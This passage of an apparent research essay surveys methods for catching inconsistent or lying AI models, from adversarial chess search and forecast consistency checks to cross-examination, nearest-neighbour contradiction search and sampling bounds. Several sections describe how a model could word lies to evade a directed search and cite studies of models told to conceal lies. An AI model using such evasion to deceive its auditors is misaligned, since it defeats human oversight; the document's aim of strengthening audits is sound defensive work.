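| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
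| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures on recommended moves by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

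### Random and genetic search compared

Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling of pawnless boards with a genetic algorithm, which works by trial and selection:

1. Start with 1,000 random boards and measure how much Leela's rating of each changes when the board is rotated by 180°.
2. Select boards with large changes.
3. Combine pairs of these boards by exchanging some of their pieces, then make a small random change to each result.
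4. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new random boards.

Both methods examined 50,000 boards, using a version of Leela with four times its usual search. The genetic algorithm ran three times.

| Difference in rating | Random search | Genetic search (range of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| Over 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| Over 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
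| Over 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Over 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

Fluri and colleagues report that the genetic search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. That ratio is for differences over 0.75 in the first run, and it is rough because random sampling found only about five such boards (0.01% of 50,000). Some of the 45 or so boards from the genetic search may also be variants of one another. But in all three runs, the genetic search found more large failures than random sampling did, and fewer small ones.

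They found a similar effect in a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case rarely changed the prediction. When they instead reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed. This search needed access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Forecasts that should fit together

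Later work has mostly turned to language models, usually without comparing the results to a random search of equal size. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) generated related questions about future events and tested the answers against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

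They scored each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the score is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but that pair scores 0.057 because the same error matters more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

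Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 groups of questions, 500 for each rule. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules but weak for others. An auditor can therefore learn something about the accuracy of forecasts for 2028 without waiting for the outcomes. However, a correlation with accuracy doesn't show that the test detects lies.

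Paleka and colleagues also tried to remove the contradictions by adjusting each forecast to fit the model's answers to related questions. The forecasts became more consistent with the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not become more consistent with other rules or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar result when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite.

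| Rule | Serious contradictions before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 19 of 175 | 5 of 175 |
| Different wordings of one question | 13 of 104 | 18 of 104 |
| Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities | 30 of 51 | 35 of 51 |

The increases in the last two rows are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement spread. This supports keeping some kinds of check out of training, since a model can improve on the kinds it was trained on and remain just as inconsistent on others.

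### Cross-examining a model about one claim

A forecasting check starts with a rule, whereas cross-examination starts with a claim and looks for questions that might expose it. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, used one model to question another in three stages:

1. The examiner reads a claim and writes questions that would help to check it.
2. The other model answers, and the examiner may ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
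3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct.

In one example, a model claimed that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. When questioned, it said that emperors didn't commonly wear beards and that no known record shows Augustus with one. The examiner rejected the claim.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. When ChatGPT examined its own answers, it rejected 71–77% of the false ones, and 75–85% of the answers it rejected were false. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18–36% of the false answers. An examination averaged about seven questions, so examining 10,000 statements would take about 70,000 questions. Using the majority verdict of three examinations raised the share of false answers caught to 76–84% but took about three times as many questions.

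Some of these rejections may not have come from contradictions. The examiner was the same model with a different prompt, so it may have rejected some answers using its own knowledge. Cohen and colleagues also counted examinations without a clear verdict, about 15% of the total, as rejections.

They read 96 of the examinations to see why the method failed. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had supported it with further false answers. They suggest that this model may hold a large set of false facts that agree with one another.

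### Asking for the same fact twice

*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He et al., 2023) uses a narrower search. For each sentence in a text, the system removes one piece of information and prompts the model to fill the gap without seeing the original sentence. A judge model then compares the two versions.

For example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William Freeman was born on 15 August 1955. When the system gave ChatGPT the preceding text and asked it to complete "He was born", it answered 1960. Freeman was actually born in 1957.

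Mündler and colleagues applied this to 360 descriptions of people, places and other subjects written by four models. They found contradictions in 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences and 22.9% of Vicuna-13B's, the weakest model. When ChatGPT checked its own text, it found 83% of the contradictions that people had identified, and 84% of the contradictions it reported were real. Vicuna-13B found only 25% of the same contradictions.

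Writing a description with ChatGPT took an average of 259 tokens (words or parts of words), and checking it for contradictions took 79 times as many. This cost only about four cents at 2023 prices, but each check of a sentence includes all the text before it, so the total text read grows with the square of the description's length.

The method compares only two versions of the same sentence, so it misses contradictions between different parts of a text. It works well when a model is guessing, because the guess may change. It is less suited to catching deliberate lies, because a model can repeat the same lie, as the models trained to lie about fruit did. Cross-examination is more likely to produce the kind of related question that made those models contradict themselves.

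### Comparing each statement with its nearest neighbours

An auditor can use software to find statements in a large written collection that are likely to conflict. The software converts each statement into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings have similar lists. The auditor then asks a judge to compare each statement with only the 20 statements most similar to it.

With 10,000 statements, checking only similar statements against each other takes at most 200,000 comparisons instead of 49,995,000. At one verdict per second, that is about 2.3 days instead of 19 months. Finding the similar statements also takes some computation, but far less than asking a language model to judge every pair.

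The search saves computation by skipping at least 99.6% of the pairs, and some of those may be contradictory. Suppose a model falsely states, "The company paid its supplier Hartley £40,000 on 3 March". The search would probably compare this with "Hartley received nothing in March", because the two statements are close. It might never compare it with "The bank froze all the company's accounts for the first week of March", which is worded very differently. In a long list of payments, the lie's 20 nearest neighbours could all be other payments to suppliers, none of which contradicts it. A model that knew how the search worked could also word a lie so that it isn't near the facts that contradict it.

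Contradictions among three statements are even harder to find, because comparing pairs cannot reveal them. The judge could instead read each statement together with all 20 of its neighbours, which takes only 10,000 readings. But this covers at most 13.3 million triples, or 0.008% of the total, and finds a contradiction only if all three statements appear together in one reading. It cannot cover a ring of 31 claims, because each reading includes only 21 statements.

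Semnani and colleagues reduce the problem of wording by letting a language model direct the search. Their system for Wikipedia, CLAIRE, reads some passages, decides what could still contradict the fact it is checking, and searches again. It can also look up unfamiliar terms and check whether passages that share a name refer to the same person. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and chatbots of their choice.

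Semnani and colleagues also used a simpler search to build a collection of contradictions. They started with 89,300 facts from important Wikipedia articles and kept the 1,880 for which the search found a possible conflict. Removing facts that the software had extracted incorrectly left 955. People confirmed that 331 of these, over a third, were inconsistent, compared with at least 3.3% in the random sample of Wikipedia.

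This made the annotators' work much more productive, but the search may have missed most of the contradictions. If 3.3% of the original 89,300 facts were inconsistent, there would have been about 2,900 inconsistent facts, almost nine times as many as the annotators confirmed. This estimate doesn't measure how many the search missed, because important articles may be more consistent than the rest of Wikipedia and incorrect extractions also affect the comparison. But it shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that the statements a search discards are consistent.

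People still need to review CLAIRE's results. On a test set from this collection, its scores ranked an inconsistent fact above a consistent one only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Checking a whole set at once

A solver doesn't need to guess which statements conflict, because it can check them all together. The difficulty is translating them. The system that Salla and colleagues tested on case files works as follows:

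1. A model answers "true", "false" or "unknown" to a question about the case.
2. The model translates its answer into logic.
3. A solver checks this against the case file and all earlier answers.
4. If there is a contradiction, the solver identifies a group of answers that clash, and the model revises one or more of them.

The first three steps took 26–33% more time than just answering the questions. Taking a majority vote of 20 answers to each question took over 2.5 times as long as answering once, and it still left 37–47% of the sets inconsistent, depending on the model. Voting can improve each answer without making the answers consistent with one another.

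These figures are approximate because the paper's results differ between comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 starts with 56% of its sets consistent in one comparison and 62% in another. The sets were also small, usually five to eight questions, and the benchmark included a formal version of every case file.

When Salla and colleagues checked a sample of the translations, about 93% were correct. If the same rate applied to the accounts, around 700 of the 10,000 statements would be mistranslated. The system treats an answer it can't translate as "unknown", which avoids false alarms but removes the answer from the check. A lie in a sentence that is hard to translate could therefore go undetected.

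Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, avoid translation by training a small language model to score whole sets of statements. For each pair of a consistent set *C* and an inconsistent set *I*, training minimises

max(0, *E*(*C*) − *E*(*I*) + α)

where *E* is the score and α is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears once the inconsistent set scores at least α more than the consistent one. The model then calls any set with a score above a chosen threshold inconsistent.

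One of the two test collections includes contradictions that pairwise checks miss, such as the combination of "the train arrives at 8 or 9", "it doesn't arrive at 8" and "it doesn't arrive at 9". The methods scored as follows on that collection, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o comparing pairs | 0.49–0.53 |
| GPT-4o reading the whole set | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini reading the whole set | 0.92 |
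| Scorer trained on both collections | 0.94 |
| Scorer trained only on the other collection | 0.43 |

The last result is hardly better than calling every set inconsistent, which scores about 0.42. The scorer had learned the contradictions in its training data but not how to recognise contradictions in general.

The scorer also did much worse on real answers. When Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o related questions separately, the scorer identified only 55% of the inconsistent sets of answers and wrongly flagged 18% of the consistent ones. If only 1% of sets were inconsistent, about one in 34 flagged sets would be flagged correctly. GPT-4o did worse at checking its own answers, identifying 39% of the inconsistent sets and wrongly flagging 20% of the consistent ones.

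Song and colleagues warn that large sets may exceed the scorer's input limit. An auditor could still use the scorer to choose which small groups a stronger judge should read first.

### Why a clean directed search proves so little

A random check that finds no failures puts a limit on the failure rate because every pair had the same chance of selection. A nearest-neighbour search gives most pairs no chance of selection, so an auditor who finds no failures in 200,000 comparisons has learned nothing about the failure rate among the other 49.8 million pairs. Fluri and colleagues similarly warn that finding no failures doesn't mean there are none.

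The chess results show that the failure rate in a directed search can overstate or understate the rate under random sampling. Small failures were about 40% rarer in the genetic search than among random boards, and large ones were at least eight times as common.

An auditor can still bound the failure rate by combining directed search with random sampling. The auditor could, for example, draw 2,500 comparisons from the 200,000 nearest-neighbour pairs and another 2,500 at random from all pairs, choosing the random ones without looking at the search results.

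| | All 5,000 random | Half random, half directed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of checking a given nearest-neighbour pair | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Chance of checking any other given pair | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Limit on the failure rate if every check is clean | 0.06% | 0.12% |

The auditor becomes 125 times as likely to check a suspicious pair, but the limit doubles. Every other pair still has some chance of being checked, so a liar can't put a contradiction where it is certain to be missed. The limit is based only on the 2,500 random comparisons, so the auditor should report those separately.

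The auditor can often do even better by choosing statements at random and searching for conflicts with each one. Comparing each of 300 random statements with its 20 nearest neighbours takes 6,000 verdicts. If one lie contradicts several true statements, the auditor can find it by starting from the lie or from any of the statements it contradicts. The last column assumes that the search finds a conflict whenever the chosen statement has one.

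| True statements the lie contradicts | Chance with 6,000 random pairs | Chance with 300 random statements and a perfect search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 28% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 95% |

A real search would do worse, but it would keep its advantage even if it missed many conflicts. If it found a conflict only 60% of the time, and its misses were independent, the last figure would fall from 95% to 84%.

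If none of the 300 searches finds a conflict, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the statements have a conflict that this method would find. To allow for missed conflicts, the auditor can plant known contradictions and measure what share the search finds. If it finds 60%, the limit on statements with any conflict rises to about 1.7%, assuming that real contradictions are no harder to find than planted ones.

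Semnani and colleagues used the same approach to estimate the rate for Wikipedia at 3.3%, which they call a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts.

### Has anyone tested a model that hides its contradictions?

No published study appears to have tested directed search against a model that was trying to hide its contradictions. In the experiments above, the contradictions came from errors, and nothing rewarded the models for hiding them.

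Cohen and colleagues came fairly close to testing directed search when they asked models to produce false claims and then cross-examined the models about them. As examiner, ChatGPT rejected 84–98% of its own false claims, depending on the dataset. But some claims were absurd, such as one placing the French town of Fontenay in Antarctica, and the experiment didn't require the models to defend their claims.

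Vaugrante and colleagues instructed the models to keep their lies consistent and returned to each lie after an unrelated task. This was a very limited search, and a questioner that adapted to the answers might have caught more.

*Lying to Win* (2026) describes a more demanding test based on a guessing game. A model secretly chooses an object, and the researchers copy the conversation several times and ask each copy about a different candidate. If every copy says no, the model has denied its own choice. But the test counts only this kind of contradiction as deception, so a model that lied without producing one would pass.

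The experiments in *Rift* (2026) include concealment. The models chose whether to lie and what lie to tell, but the researchers told them to make their lies sound natural so that the user would never suspect. A measurement of the models' internal activity still separated the lies perfectly from truthful answers, although the tests used only a few dozen facts. The researchers didn't search the models' answers for contradictions, so the result doesn't show whether concealment would defeat such a search.

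Researchers could test this by training a model to lie, rewarding it for evading a particular directed search, and then comparing that search with random sampling using the same number of checks. If the model learned which pairs of affirmations the search tends to examine, random sampling might find more inconsistencies.
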